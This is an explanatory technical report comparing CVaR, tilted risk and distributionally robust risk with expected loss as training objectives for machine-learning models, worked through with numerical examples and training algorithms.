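# How CVaR, tilted risk and distributionally robust risk weight large losses compared with expected loss

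## Loss distributions, the average and the upper tail

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), tilted risk and distributionally robust risk measure how badly a model performs. Machine-learning models are normally trained to minimize their average loss. Each of these risks replaces the average with a number that gives more weight to the worst cases, in the hope that the trained model will make fewer rare, severe errors. Like the average, each one summarizes the distribution of the model's losses.

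### Losses and their average

A loss function measures how badly a model did on a case, and the number it returns is called the loss. The simplest one returns 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For forecasts of a quantity, the usual choice is the squared difference between the forecast and the true value. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, it is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer. This loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9 and about 6.9 if it was 0.001, and it has no upper limit.

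A fixed model's loss on a randomly drawn case is a random number. The *loss distribution* gives the possible losses and their probabilities. The right-or-wrong loss takes only two values, so the error rate determines the whole distribution, and two models with the same average loss have the same distribution. The tail is worth studying separately when some errors produce larger losses than others.

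The *expected loss* is the mean of the loss distribution. Multiply each possible loss by its probability and add up. Developers can't compute it exactly, since they don't know the distribution that future cases will come from. They have a training sample, and the standard recipe, *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), is to choose the model h with the smallest average loss on the n cases z₁, …, zₙ in that sample:

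minimise over h: (1/n) × [ℓ(h; z₁) + … + ℓ(h; zₙ)]

If the training cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the future ones, the sample average should be close to the expected loss. In *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk*, Holland and Tanabe (2023) find that expected loss is at or near the centre of most of the field's influential textbooks. They argue that the mean is only one property of the loss distribution, and that there is no reason in principle to consider only the mean, apart from technical convenience and precedent.

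### Model A and model B

Suppose a developer has to choose between two models. Model A loses 1 on every case. Model B loses 0.5 on 99% of cases and 40 on the other 1%. The unit can be anything, say thousands of dollars of damage. The expected losses are:

- Model A: 1
- Model B: 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 40 = 0.495 + 0.4 = 0.895

So ERM picks B, at least on a sample that roughly mirrors these proportions. (The share of severe cases in a real sample will wander. B keeps the lower average as long as that share stays below about 1.27%.)

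The severe cases make up only 1% of B's cases but contribute 0.4 of its mean loss of 0.895, or nearly 45%. If the severe loss rose from 40 to 60, B's mean would rise to 1.095 and ERM would switch to A. Each loss adds its size times its probability to the mean, so a loss of 40 on 1% of cases adds 0.4, the same as a loss of 4 on 10% of cases or 400 on 0.1% of cases.

Because of that fixed rate, models with very different worst losses can have the same mean. If B's severe loss is 50.5, its mean is exactly 1, the same as A's. A model that loses 500.5 on one case in a thousand and 0.5 on the rest also has a mean of 1. The means alone give no reason to prefer any of these models, although the worst possible loss is 1 under A and 500.5 under the last. In *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, a history of the subject from a control engineering perspective, Wang and Chapman (2021) call it a key limitation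 of expectations that they discard everything about the cost distribution except its mean.

Good results on easy cases can also offset bad ones elsewhere. B's loss is 0.5 lower on 99% of cases, which reduces its average by 0.495, more than the 0.39 added by a loss that is 39 higher on the remaining 1%. Royset (2022), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, regards such a trade as reasonable when a decision repeats many times, fluctuations matter little and the assumed probabilities are accurate enough to give the right mean. Royset gives the example of a driverless car, which repeats its task constantly but still can't make up for a terrible trip with many excellent ones.

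Even together, the mean and standard deviation may not show how large the losses can get. Royset constructs two distributions that are mirror images of each other around the same mean, −1/3 (a negative loss is a gain). One has a long, thin tail of high losses reaching 1, while the other has its long tail on the low side and never exceeds 1/3. Their standard deviations are also equal, because standard deviation counts deviations below the mean the same as those above it. A summary can distinguish the two distributions only if it treats high losses differently from low ones.

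### Quantiles, tails and risks

One obvious candidate is a *quantile*. Sort the losses from best to worst. The β-quantile is the smallest number u such that at least a fraction β of the probability lies at or below it:

Q(β) = min { u : P(L ≤ u) ≥ β }

Here L is the random loss. In finance, the β-quantile of L is called *value-at-risk* (VaR), and the probability that L exceeds it is at most 1−β. The *upper tail* consists of the largest losses and their probabilities. It has no sharp starting point, but a quantile is a convenient way to choose one.

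A quantile summarizes the tail poorly, though. For model B, every quantile up to and including the 0.99-quantile equals 0.5, and would still equal 0.5 if the severe loss were 40 million. B therefore looks twice as good as A by VaR at β = 0.99, which does not reflect how severe the rare failures are, whereas the mean does. Royset's mirror-image pair shows the same defect. The 0.8-quantile is 0.106 for the distribution that reaches up to 1 and 0.122 for the one that stops at 1/3, so the quantile is lower for the distribution with the worse extreme.

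A *risk* is a rule that turns a loss distribution into one number to minimise. Royset's definition also requires that if the loss is certain to equal some number, the risk equals that number. Model A always loses 1, so every risk in this sense gives A the value 1, and the choice between the models depends on whether a given risk is above or below 1 for B. For B, the mean is 0.895 and the maximum, which is also a risk, is 40. The maximum would be 40 however improbable the severe case was. CVaR and tilted risk each have a setting that moves them between the mean and the maximum.

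Older texts use "risk" more narrowly, for the expected loss and nothing else. The name "empirical risk minimisation" is a leftover of that usage.

### Where the alternatives came from

Holland and Tanabe trace the expected value to letters by the Bernoullis and Gabriel Cramer in the early eighteenth century. The St Petersburg game, from the same period, raised doubts about relying on it. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and collects 2 ducats if that took one toss, 4 if it took two, 8 if it took three, and so on. The expected payout is infinite, yet it seems irrational to pay a large sum to play. Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the logarithm of the payout instead of the payout itself. The plain average nonetheless became the standard in statistics after Abraham Wald framed inference as minimising expected loss in 1939, and learning theorists such as Vladimir Vapnik and David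 Haussler later built on the same approach.

CVaR, the average loss over the worst 1−β fraction of cases, comes from finance. Banks and insurers needed to know how much money to hold against future losses, and Royset traces the theory of risk measures to that problem. Artzner and colleagues set out axioms for such measures in 1999. A year later Rockafellar and Uryasev published the formula that makes CVaR practical to minimise.

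Tilted risk averages the exponential of the loss, then takes a logarithm to return to the original units. It comes from control, the engineering of systems that act over time, and *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) equates it with the entropic risk of Howard and Matheson (1972).

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) comes from operations research and addresses a different concern, that the probabilities may be wrong. The planner may not mind large losses in themselves but distrusts the probabilities, and so prepares for the worst average loss over a set of distributions. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Machine learning now commonly uses sets that contain every distribution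 within some radius of the observed data. These came much later, and Ben-Tal and colleagues (2013) were among the first to work on them. The concerns about probabilities and large losses are closely related because, as Kuhn and colleagues explain, any risk that satisfies the 1999 axioms and a technical continuity condition equals a worst-case average over some set of distributions.

"Robust" has a different meaning in classical statistics, where a robust method limits the influence of bad data points, generally by giving extreme observations less weight. DRO tends to give large losses more weight. Kuhn and colleagues note that many estimators from robust statistics correspond to an optimistic counterpart of DRO, which uses the best distribution in the set instead of the worst.

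Machine learning adopted these ideas piecemeal. Wang and Chapman credit Heger with bringing several risks to the field in 1994, including one that resembles VaR. In 2000 Schölkopf and colleagues introduced the ν-support vector machine, a classification algorithm, without referring to finance; *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2019) cites later work that interprets it as a CVaR method. Holland and Tanabe list a 2007 paper by Kashima as an early deliberate use of CVaR and a 2016 paper by Namkoong and Duchi as a key early work on DRO. Tilted risk appeared under its present name in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020). *Risk-Entropic Flow Matching* (2025) applies it to a generative modeling technique, flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise step by step into realistic data.

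### Holland's claim

Holland (2023), in *Flexible risk design using bi-directional dispersion*, writes that CVaR, tilted risk and DRO risk are each "at least as sensitive as the mean" to the tail on what he calls the "upside". This is the upper end of the loss distribution, where the bad outcomes are, so the word means the opposite of what it does in finance. Holland makes the comparison partly to motivate a new family of risks that respond to unusually low losses as well as unusually high ones.

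The abstract states the claim without conditions. The body of the paper restricts it to β above zero for CVaR and γ above zero for tilted risk, but also extends it to "even robust variants of DRO risk". That extension looks doubtful, because Holland and Tanabe describe a variant, due to Zhai and colleagues, that emphasises difficult cases up to a threshold and ignores everything beyond it. It is hard to see how such a risk could respond to the very largest losses as strongly as the mean does.

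Whether the standard versions are at least as sensitive to severe losses as the mean depends on what "sensitive" means. It could mean that the risk never falls below the mean, that it rises at least as fast as the mean when a severe loss gets worse, or that, in training, a severe case influences the model at least as much as it would under plain averaging. A risk can meet one of these conditions without meeting all of them. CVaR with β = 0.99 is never below the mean, but it gives no weight to a loss at the 0.95-quantile, which may be large by any ordinary standard.

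### Notation

Throughout this report, a higher loss is worse. CVaR, tilted risk and distributionally robust risk each have one parameter that controls how far they depart from the mean loss. The literature has no standard symbols for these parameters.

| Setting | Meaning | Where the risk equals the mean | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | Quantile level: CVaR averages the worst 1−β of cases | β = 0 | α = β in Royset; α = 1−β in Wang and Chapman |
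| γ | Tilt: values above zero stress large losses | in the limit as γ goes to 0 | t = γ in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*; θ = −2γ in Wang and Chapman |
| a | Radius of the set of distributions around the data distribution | a = 0, when the set holds only the data distribution | ε = a in Holland and Tanabe |

The names also vary. Royset calls CVaR the superquantile, and other authors call it expected shortfall or average value-at-risk. Tilted risk with γ above zero is also called entropic risk or exponential utility. The sign of the tilt needs the most care when converting results, because a negative γ is valid but gives large losses less weight than expected loss does. A θ of −2 in Wang and Chapman's formula is a γ of 1 here, and their risk-averse range, θ below zero, corresponds to γ above zero.

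## CVaR, the average of the worst cases

CVaR at level β is the average loss over the worst 1−β of cases, so at β = 0.95 it averages the worst 5%. These cases begin at VaR, the β-quantile of the loss.

Model B from the earlier example loses 0.5 on 99% of cases and 40 on the other 1%. At β = 0.99 the worst 1% consists of exactly the severe cases, so B's CVaR is 40. At β = 0.95 the worst 5% also takes in four percentage points of ordinary cases:

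(0.01 × 40 + 0.04 × 0.5) / 0.05 = 8.4

Model A's CVaR is 1 at every level. B has the lower mean loss, but A has the lower CVaR at both levels. Up to β = 0.99, B's CVaR is 0.5 + 0.395/(1−β), which exceeds 1 when β is above 0.21, so even averaging over the worst three quarters of cases makes A the better choice.

### When the quantile falls on a lump

Many papers, including Holland's, define CVaR as the mean loss given a loss at or above the quantile, E[L | L ≥ Q(β)]. *Lower- and upper-C² integrands* (2026) points out that this formula agrees with CVaR when the loss distribution is continuous. It can differ from CVaR when a single loss value has positive probability, as both of B's values do. B's quantile is 0.5 at β = 0.95 and at β = 0.99, and all of its losses are at least 0.5, so the formula gives the plain mean, 0.895, at both levels.

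Replacing "at or above" with "above" doesn't fix this. The formula then gives 40 at both levels, which is right at 0.99 and wrong at 0.95. For model A it gives nothing at all, since no loss exceeds the quantile. The correct rule takes everything above the quantile q = Q(β), then just enough of the lump at q to fill the group up to 1−β:

CVaR = ( E[L · 1(L > q)] + q × (P(L ≤ q) − β) ) / (1−β)

Here 1(L > q) equals 1 when the loss is above q and 0 otherwise.

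A training sample is all lumps, because each of its n cases has probability 1/n. If (1−β)n is a whole number, CVaR is the average of the (1−β)n largest losses, as *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) notes. Otherwise, the average also includes a fraction of the next largest loss. *A Model-Based Method for Minimizing CVaR and Beyond* (Meng and Gower, 2023) uses the conditional definition to argue, incorrectly, that CVaR equals the ordinary average at β = 1/n. CVaR at that setting leaves out the smallest loss. For two cases with losses of 0 and 10, the conditional definition gives 5 at β = 1/2, but CVaR is 10. The difference is negligible in a large sample.

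### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Sorting losses is awkward during training, because the order can change with every update to the model. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, replaced the sorting with a minimisation over one extra number, θ:

CVaR = min over θ of { θ + E[(L − θ)₊] / (1−β) }

The term (L − θ)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds θ, or zero if it doesn't.

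To see why this works, raise θ by a tiny amount δ. The first term grows by δ. Every loss above θ now exceeds it by δ less, so the second term shrinks by δ × P(L > θ)/(1−β). The slope of the whole expression is therefore

1 − P(L > θ)/(1−β)

This is negative while more than 1−β of the probability lies above θ, so raising θ lowers the expression until no more than 1−β lies above θ. The β-quantile q is the smallest θ that meets this condition, so the best θ is the VaR. Substituting θ = q into the expression and collecting terms gives the formula above that handles lumps of probability.

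For B at β = 0.95, the expression is smallest at θ = 0.5, where it equals 0.5 + (0.01 × 39.5)/0.05 = 8.4. At β = 0.99, the slope is zero between 0.5 and 40, so every θ in that range gives the minimum, 40. VaR is the left end of the range, 0.5.

The formula makes CVaR an optimised certainty equivalent (OCE), a risk of the form min over θ of θ + E[φ(L − θ)], with φ(x) = max(0, x)/(1−β). It also simplifies training, because a developer can minimise over the model and θ together instead of finding the quantile for each candidate model. The same minimisation also gives the VaR. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the joint problem is convex too, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

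### Which cases count, and how much

With θ at its best value, small changes in θ have no first-order effect, so the gradient with respect to the model comes only from the excess term. Each case above the quantile contributes its usual gradient times 1/(1−β), and each case below it contributes nothing. The mean gives every case a weight of 1. CVaR gives tail cases a weight of 20 at β = 0.95 and 100 at β = 0.99. Cases exactly at the quantile share whatever weight remains, so that the average weight is still 1. (Equivalently, CVaR is the largest average loss that any reweighting of the cases can produce if no case's weight may exceed 1/(1−β).)

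Two variations on model B show what these weights imply.

| Model | Mean | VaR, β = 0.99 | CVaR, β = 0.95 | CVaR, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: 0.5 on 99%, 40 on 1% | 0.895 | 0.5 | 8.4 | 40 |
| B with a severe loss of 60 | 1.095 | 0.5 | 12.4 | 60 |
| B with a loss of 10 on a further 4% | 1.275 | 10 | 16 | 40 |

When the severe loss rises from 40 to 60, CVaR at β = 0.99 also rises by 20, while VaR doesn't change. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, present this ability to measure losses beyond VaR as a main advantage of CVaR. But they note that working with CVaR, VaR or variance is equivalent for portfolios with normally distributed returns.

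The last row of the table shows that CVaR can also miss large losses. Four cases in a hundred now lose 10 instead of 0.5, which raises the mean by over 40%, yet CVaR at β = 0.99 doesn't change. A developer who trains at that level has no incentive to fix those cases. At β = 0.95 they count in full, so choosing β means deciding which failures can be ignored.

CVaR gives all losses in the tail equal weight, so taking one unit off a loss of 4,000 lowers it as much as taking one unit off a loss of 41. At β = 0.99, a model that loses 40 on every case in its worst 1% has the same CVaR as one that loses 391 on a tenth of its worst 1% and 1 on the rest. The objection that the mean lets mild results offset terrible ones therefore still applies, but only among the worst cases.

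The zero weights are a practical problem as well. Neural networks usually train on small random batches of cases. At β = 0.99, a batch of 64 contains no tail case at all about 53% of the time, and when one does appear its gradient arrives multiplied by 100. Most of the computation goes to cases that contribute nothing, and the few useful updates are large and noisy. (Setting θ separately within each small batch would also bias the estimate of CVaR.)

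### Training the model and θ together

The most direct training method applies gradient descent to the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Meng and Gower write it out for one case at a time, with a step size λ that shrinks as training goes on:

1. Draw a random training case and compute its loss.
2. If the loss is at or below θ, leave the model alone and lower θ by λ.
3. If the loss is above θ, move the model against the gradient of the loss, with step size λ/(1−β), and raise θ by λβ/(1−β).
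4. Repeat, and at the end return the average of the models and thresholds along the way.

At β = 0.99, θ falls by λ after each loss below it and rises by 99λ after each loss above it. These moves balance when one loss in a hundred exceeds θ, so the method finds the quantile without sorting the losses.

Meng and Gower report that this method is very sensitive to the step size and may diverge. They give two reasons. First, θ has the same units as the loss, say dollars, while the model's parameters do not, so no single default step size can suit both across different problems. Second, each update approximates the excess (L − θ)₊ by a straight line that continues below zero, although the excess is never negative. Their alternative, SPL+, uses a separate step size for θ and cuts an update short where the predicted excess reaches zero. Each step takes about as much computation as before, and in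 their experiments SPL+ worked with a wider range of step sizes. It still draws cases uniformly, so at a high β most draws are easy cases.

### Adaptive sampling

*Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi et al., NeurIPS 2020) reduces that waste by drawing hard cases more often and then treating each one as an ordinary training case. Of the N training cases, k = (1−β)N are in the tail. The algorithm keeps a positive number wᵢ for each case, and these numbers are initially equal.

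1. Convert the numbers into sampling probabilities, qᵢ = (1/k) × c·wᵢ/(1 + c·wᵢ), choosing c so that they sum to 1. No case can get a probability above 1/k, which matches CVaR's cap on case weights.
2. Draw a case i with these probabilities.
3. Take a normal gradient step on that case, without multiplying by 1/(1−β).
4. Multiply wᵢ by exp(η × loss/qᵢ), where η is a learning rate. Dividing by qᵢ compensates for the fact that the algorithm rarely visits, and so rarely updates, unlikely cases.

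Training starts as ERM and gradually concentrates on the k worst cases. The formula in step 1 approximates a probability distribution over all subsets of size k, because there are too many subsets to list. With a suitable data structure, each draw takes time proportional to log N.

The paper treats the procedure as a game in which the model minimises the loss and the sampler maximises it. For losses between 0 and 1, it proves that after T steps the expected CVaR on a training set of N cases exceeds the best achievable by at most a term of order √(N log N / T) plus the error of the model's optimiser. If constants are ignored, that term takes about 11 passes through 50,000 training cases to fall below 1, which is the full range of the loss. For neural networks, the size of the optimiser's error is assumed, because nobody can guarantee that gradient descent finds a near-best model.

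The experiments compared adaptive sampling with ERM, direct descent on the θ formula using uniform batches, and a smoothed version of that formula. On linear regression tasks at β = 0.99, adaptive sampling and direct descent both cut the tail loss sharply in some cases. On a computer performance dataset, CVaR fell from 9.95 under ERM to 2.32 under adaptive sampling and 2.12 under direct descent, while the average loss rose from 0.30 to 0.58 and 0.57 respectively. The classification results were less straightforward. The table gives test results from Curi and colleagues for Adult, a set of census records, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

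| Data | Method | Accuracy | CVaR | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | ERM | 0.85 | 3.13 | 0.32 |
| Adult | θ formula | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Adult | Adaptive sampling | 0.85 | 1.95 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | ERM | 0.94 | 2.49 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | θ formula | 0.59 | 2.02 | 1.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive sampling | 0.94 | 2.36 | 0.25 |

On Adult, the θ formula produced a classifier that gives both answers probabilities close to one half. At exactly one half, the cross-entropy loss is ln 2, or 0.69, on every case, so the mean and the CVaR are both 0.69. Like model A, such a classifier is never badly wrong but not much use. Judged by CVaR alone, it beat adaptive sampling by a wide margin. Curi and colleagues attribute the θ formula's poor results in deep learning to noisy gradients, and they have evidence for this. Training accuracy with the formula never passed 70%, whereas adaptive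 sampling reached 85% in 7 passes through the data and ERM reached it in 9. But noise can't fully explain the result on Adult, where the formula's classifier has the lower CVaR. Adaptive sampling seems to have produced the more useful classifier partly because it minimised CVaR less completely.

Adaptive sampling's gain over ERM on CIFAR-10 was also small, 2.36 against 2.49, and its standard deviation across runs was about 0.1. The benefit was clearer on some tasks where the class proportions differed between training and test data. On Splice, a DNA sequence dataset, accuracy was 0.84 with adaptive sampling at β = 0.9 and 0.50 with ERM, but on a German credit dataset both scored 0.48. Repeating cases from the rare class, a standard remedy, raised accuracy on Splice to 0.61 with ERM and 0.89 with adaptive sampling, so the two techniques can work together.

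### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Adaptive sampling is still used as a baseline, and *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) re-implements it for that purpose. Newer work has mostly focused on the optimisation itself, mainly on smoothing the jump in case weight at the quantile. *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (2025) relates its smoothing method to two from 2020 and adds bounds on how far the smoothed objective can be from CVaR. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* derives a smooth surrogate for a different kind of loss, the extra cost of a decision based on predicted instead of true costs.

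*Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Asness, Keith and colleagues, 2026) combines smoothing with adaptive sampling. Case weights follow an S-shaped curve between zero and 1/(1−β) and never reach either value. Because no weight is exactly zero, a case that has a low loss early on can still be sampled and can return to the tail later. If weights could be zero, the algorithm could get stuck with the wrong set of tail cases.

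They tested the method on a linear classifier with 20,000 synthetic cases. At β = 0.98, it came within 0.001 of the best objective value after 71 evaluations of the objective and its gradient, while a subgradient method with adaptive step sizes needed 880. Its lead over stronger competitors was smaller. To get within 0.00001, it needed 602 evaluations, while Shor's r-algorithm, an established method, needed 762. The new method computed about a quarter as many individual losses as the r-algorithm but twice as many individual gradients. The version that uses random batches converged faster than the baseline at every batch size tested, but each step required more computation. The convergence proof covers only convex losses, which excludes neural networks.

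For sparse linear models, where most coefficients are zero, using curvature as well as gradients can save a lot of time. *A Semismooth Newton Augmented Lagrangian Method for Sparse Spectral Risk Optimization* (2026) reports fitting a CVaR classifier to 151 breast-cancer cases with 54,675 features in 4.4 seconds, compared with 245 seconds for another solver.

In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, CVaR gives zero weight to all but the worst attempts, so the model learns only from those. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds a second training signal from a network that predicts the quantiles of the outcome. If this signal fades out as training proceeds, the convergence guarantees of ordinary CVaR training still hold.

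## Tilted risk, which weights losses exponentially

CVaR gives every case in the tail the same weight and every case below it none. Tilted risk has no cut-off. It weights each case in proportion to the exponential of its loss, so a worse case always counts for more and no case drops out entirely. The definition is

R(γ) = (1/γ) log E[exp(γL)]

where log is the natural logarithm and the tilt γ is above zero. Model A, which always loses 1, scores 1 at every γ.

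### Between the mean and the maximum

When γ is close to zero, exp(γL) is about 1 + γL. Its mean is about 1 + γE[L], the logarithm of that is about γE[L], and dividing by γ leaves the expected loss.

For large γ, let M be the largest possible loss and p its probability. The worst cases alone contribute p × exp(γM) to the average of the exponentials, and the whole average can't exceed exp(γM). Taking logarithms and dividing by γ gives

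M − log(1/p)/γ ≤ R(γ) ≤ M

so tilted risk approaches the maximum as γ grows. In a training sample of n cases, p is at least 1/n, which puts tilted risk within log(n)/γ of the largest loss. (If losses have no upper limit, tilted risk can be infinite.) *Multilevel Stochastic Gradient Descent for Risk-Averse PDE-Constrained Optimization* (2026) adds that the risk rises strictly with γ unless the loss is constant.

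Model B loses 0.5 on 99% of cases and 40 on the rest. At γ = 0.01 its tilted risk is

100 × log(0.99 × exp(0.005) + 0.01 × exp(0.4)) ≈ 0.98

and B still beats A. At γ = 0.1 the same calculation gives 4.62, and B loses badly. Because B's score only ever rises with γ, the ranking flips exactly once, between 0.011 and 0.012.

### Mean plus variance

Keeping one more term in each approximation shows what a small tilt adds. The exponential is about 1 + γL + γ²L²/2, and log(1 + x) is about x − x²/2. Combining them and dropping everything beyond γ² gives γE[L] + γ²(E[L²] − E[L]²)/2. Dividing by γ leaves

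R(γ) ≈ mean + (γ/2) × variance

The formula is exact at every γ when losses are normally distributed, and *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples* (2026) uses this case to check its estimates of tilted risk against the exact value.

B's losses are far from normal. Their variance is 15.4, so the formula gives 0.97 at γ = 0.01, close to the true value of 0.98, but only 1.67 at γ = 0.1, where the true value is 4.62. The next term in the expansion is γ²/6 times the third central moment, the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is positive when the long tail is on the high side. This is the first term that differs between Royset's mirror-image distributions, which have the same mean and variance. It grows with the square of γ, so a very small tilt barely separates the distributions.

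### γ has units

The ranking flips near γ = 0.0116 only if losses are measured in thousands of dollars. In dollars, A loses 1,000 and B loses 500 or 40,000. If γ stays at 0.01, B's tilted risk is now about 39,500 and A's is 1,000, so A is the better model, although B was better at the same γ when losses were in thousands. Dividing γ by 1,000 restores the original ranking. In general, multiplying every loss by c has the same effect on the choice of model as multiplying γ by c.

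By contrast, converting losses from thousands of dollars to dollars multiplies every CVaR value by 1,000 and leaves every ranking unchanged, because β is a fraction of cases and has no units. One of the 1999 axioms for a "coherent" risk measure requires it to scale in proportion to the loss. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that tilted risk, unlike CVaR, is not coherent.

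Measuring cross-entropy in bits instead of nats multiplies every loss by 1.44. ERM and CVaR would still give the same model, but for tilted risk the change is equivalent to raising γ by 44%. Losses also tend to shrink during training, and as the gaps between them narrow, a fixed γ weights the cases more evenly. Adding a constant to every loss doesn't change which model minimizes tilted risk, since it only adds the same constant to the risk.

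### Case weights

Differentiating the definition with respect to the model's parameters gives E[exp(γL) × gradient of L] / E[exp(γL)]. The case weight is therefore

exp(γL) / E[exp(γL)] = exp(γ(L − R(γ)))

The second form shows that a case counts for more than it would under plain averaging exactly when its loss exceeds the tilted risk. Each extra unit of loss multiplies the weight by exp(γ), so at γ = 0.1 it doubles about every 7 units. For model B:

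| γ | Tilted risk | Mean + (γ/2) × variance | Weight of an ordinary case | Weight of a severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 0.895 | 0.895 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.995 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 4.62 | 1.67 | 0.66 | 34 |
| 1 | 35.4 | 8.62 | almost 0 | 100 |

At γ = 1 the weights are nearly the same as those of CVaR at β = 0.99. At γ = 0.1 the severe cases get much more weight than normal while the ordinary ones keep two thirds of theirs, a combination that CVaR can't produce.

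Tilted risk can also differ between tails that have the same CVaR. If B lost 391 on a tenth of its worst 1% and 1 on the rest of that 1%, its mean and its CVaR at β = 0.99 would not change, but its tilted risk at γ = 0.01 would rise from 0.98 to 5.25.

### When a rare loss takes over

Suppose a model loses nothing on most cases and s with a small probability t. The average of the exponentials is then about 1 + t × exp(γs). The 1 comes from the ordinary cases, and the rare loss overtakes it when

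γs > log(1/t)

Beyond that point, tilted risk is roughly s − log(1/t)/γ, the rare loss minus a discount for its rarity.

The discount is small because the logarithm grows slowly. At γ = 0.1, a loss with a probability of one in a hundred begins to dominate tilted risk at a size of about 46, and a loss with a probability of one in a million at about 138. The second loss is 10,000 times rarer but needs to be only three times larger. To add as much to the mean as the first, it would need to be 10,000 times larger. If a loss of 200 occurs in one case in a million and there is no loss otherwise, the mean is 0.0002, CVaR at β = 0.99 is 0.02, and tilted risk at γ = 0.1 is about 62.

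Severe cases start to dominate B's score at a γ of about 0.115, ten times the value at which the ranking flipped. B led A by only 0.105 on the mean, so its severe cases could put it behind A at a γ much too small for them to dominate its score.

### Training on tilted risk

*Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* proposed tilted risk as a general replacement for the average training loss. The same team published a longer account, Li, Beirami and colleagues (2023), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*. If the computer can go through the whole training sample at every step, the algorithm differs little from ordinary gradient descent:

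1. Compute the loss and the gradient for every case.
2. Compute the tilted risk R of the sample.
3. Multiply each gradient by exp(γ(loss − R)).
4. Move the model against the average of the weighted gradients.

A larger tilt γ makes the objective more sharply curved, and when γ is large, the safe step size shrinks in proportion to 1/γ. Even so, Li and colleagues needed at most twice as many iterations as for ERM at every tilt they tried.

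For models such as linear and logistic regression, *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* proves that as γ rises, the trained model's largest loss never goes up and its average loss never goes down. It also states that the variance of the losses never goes up, but the theorem in the 2023 version guarantees a fall in the ordinary variance only for a small step away from γ = 0. These results don't cover neural networks.

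### Why small batches underestimate the tilt

When training uses small random batches, the batch average of exp(γL) is an unbiased estimate, but its logarithm is too low on average. The logarithm is concave, so an underestimate lowers it by more than an equally large overestimate raises it.

For Model B, more than half of all batches of 64 contain no severe case and give an estimate of 0.5. At γ = 0.1, the average estimate over all possible batches is 3.85, while the true value is 4.62. The gradient is also affected if the developer computes the case weights within each batch, because the severe cases then receive 24% of the total weight on average instead of the correct 34%. In a batch of one, the single case always has a weight of 1, so the method becomes ERM.

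One remedy is a bigger batch. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) notes that training with within-batch weights minimises a slightly different objective, and chooses the batch size to keep the difference below the error the developer will accept.

Li and colleagues instead carry an estimate of the tilted risk from one batch to the next. After each batch, they update it to

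R ← (1/γ) log((1 − λ) exp(γR) + λ exp(γR_batch))

where R_batch is the tilted risk of the current batch and λ sets how quickly the estimate forgets old batches. They then weight each case by exp(γ(loss − R)). A severe case is thus compared with many recent batches and not only with the 63 other cases that happen to accompany it. The average inside the logarithm is unbiased as long as the model stands still. Some error remains because the model moves and because the weights divide by this average, but the error is smaller than with a single batch. In their convergence proofs, the constants can grow exponentially with γ times the range of the losses. Li and colleagues saw no such slowdown in their experiments and suspect that the proof technique is to blame.

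Other algorithms also rely on running estimates. *An Online Method for A Class of Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) treats the objective as one function nested inside another and uses estimates designed to reduce sampling noise. *Communication-Efficient Federated Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) applies the tilt to the average losses of many separate clients, which adds another layer of nesting and requires another running average. *Optimal Momentum Methods for Stochastic Multilevel Compositional Optimization* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) handles any number of layers. Its method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples to bring the gradient's size below ε, which is the best possible rate even for an ordinary average under standard smoothness assumptions. The simplest version needs batches that grow with the length of the training run. A second version avoids this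 by correcting each running estimate for the latest model update and limiting how large the estimate can get.

The logarithm can also be removed altogether. Tilted risk is an optimised certainty equivalent, like CVaR, and equals

min over θ of { θ + E[(exp(γ(L − θ)) − 1)/γ] }

The best θ equals the tilted risk. Because the expectation is on the outside, any batch gives an unbiased gradient for the model and θ together, but a few enormous exponentials can make training fail. *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* replaces the exponential with a function that starts out exponential and gradually becomes linear, which caps the case weights. This introduces an approximation error that the developer controls and that doesn't depend on batch size. On 20,640 California housing records, this method and within-batch weighting performed about equally well with batches of 1,000, and the new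 method was usually better with batches of 10 or 100.

### One case at a time

Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, consider data that stream in one case at a time. They drop the logarithm from tilted risk and minimise (1/γ) exp(γ × loss), so each case has weight exp(γ × loss), which doesn't depend on the other cases. Over the whole distribution, this objective has the same minimiser as tilted risk, because taking a logarithm doesn't change which model has the lowest value.

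The tests used only small synthetic problems. In one, 90% of points lay near a line and 10% near a parallel line four units higher. At γ = 0.5, the fitted line moved to a position between the two groups. In the other, a linear classifier had to detect a class that made up 10% of a stream of 4,000 cases. At γ = 0.2, it caught more of the rare cases than it did under ERM, but it also raised more false alarms.

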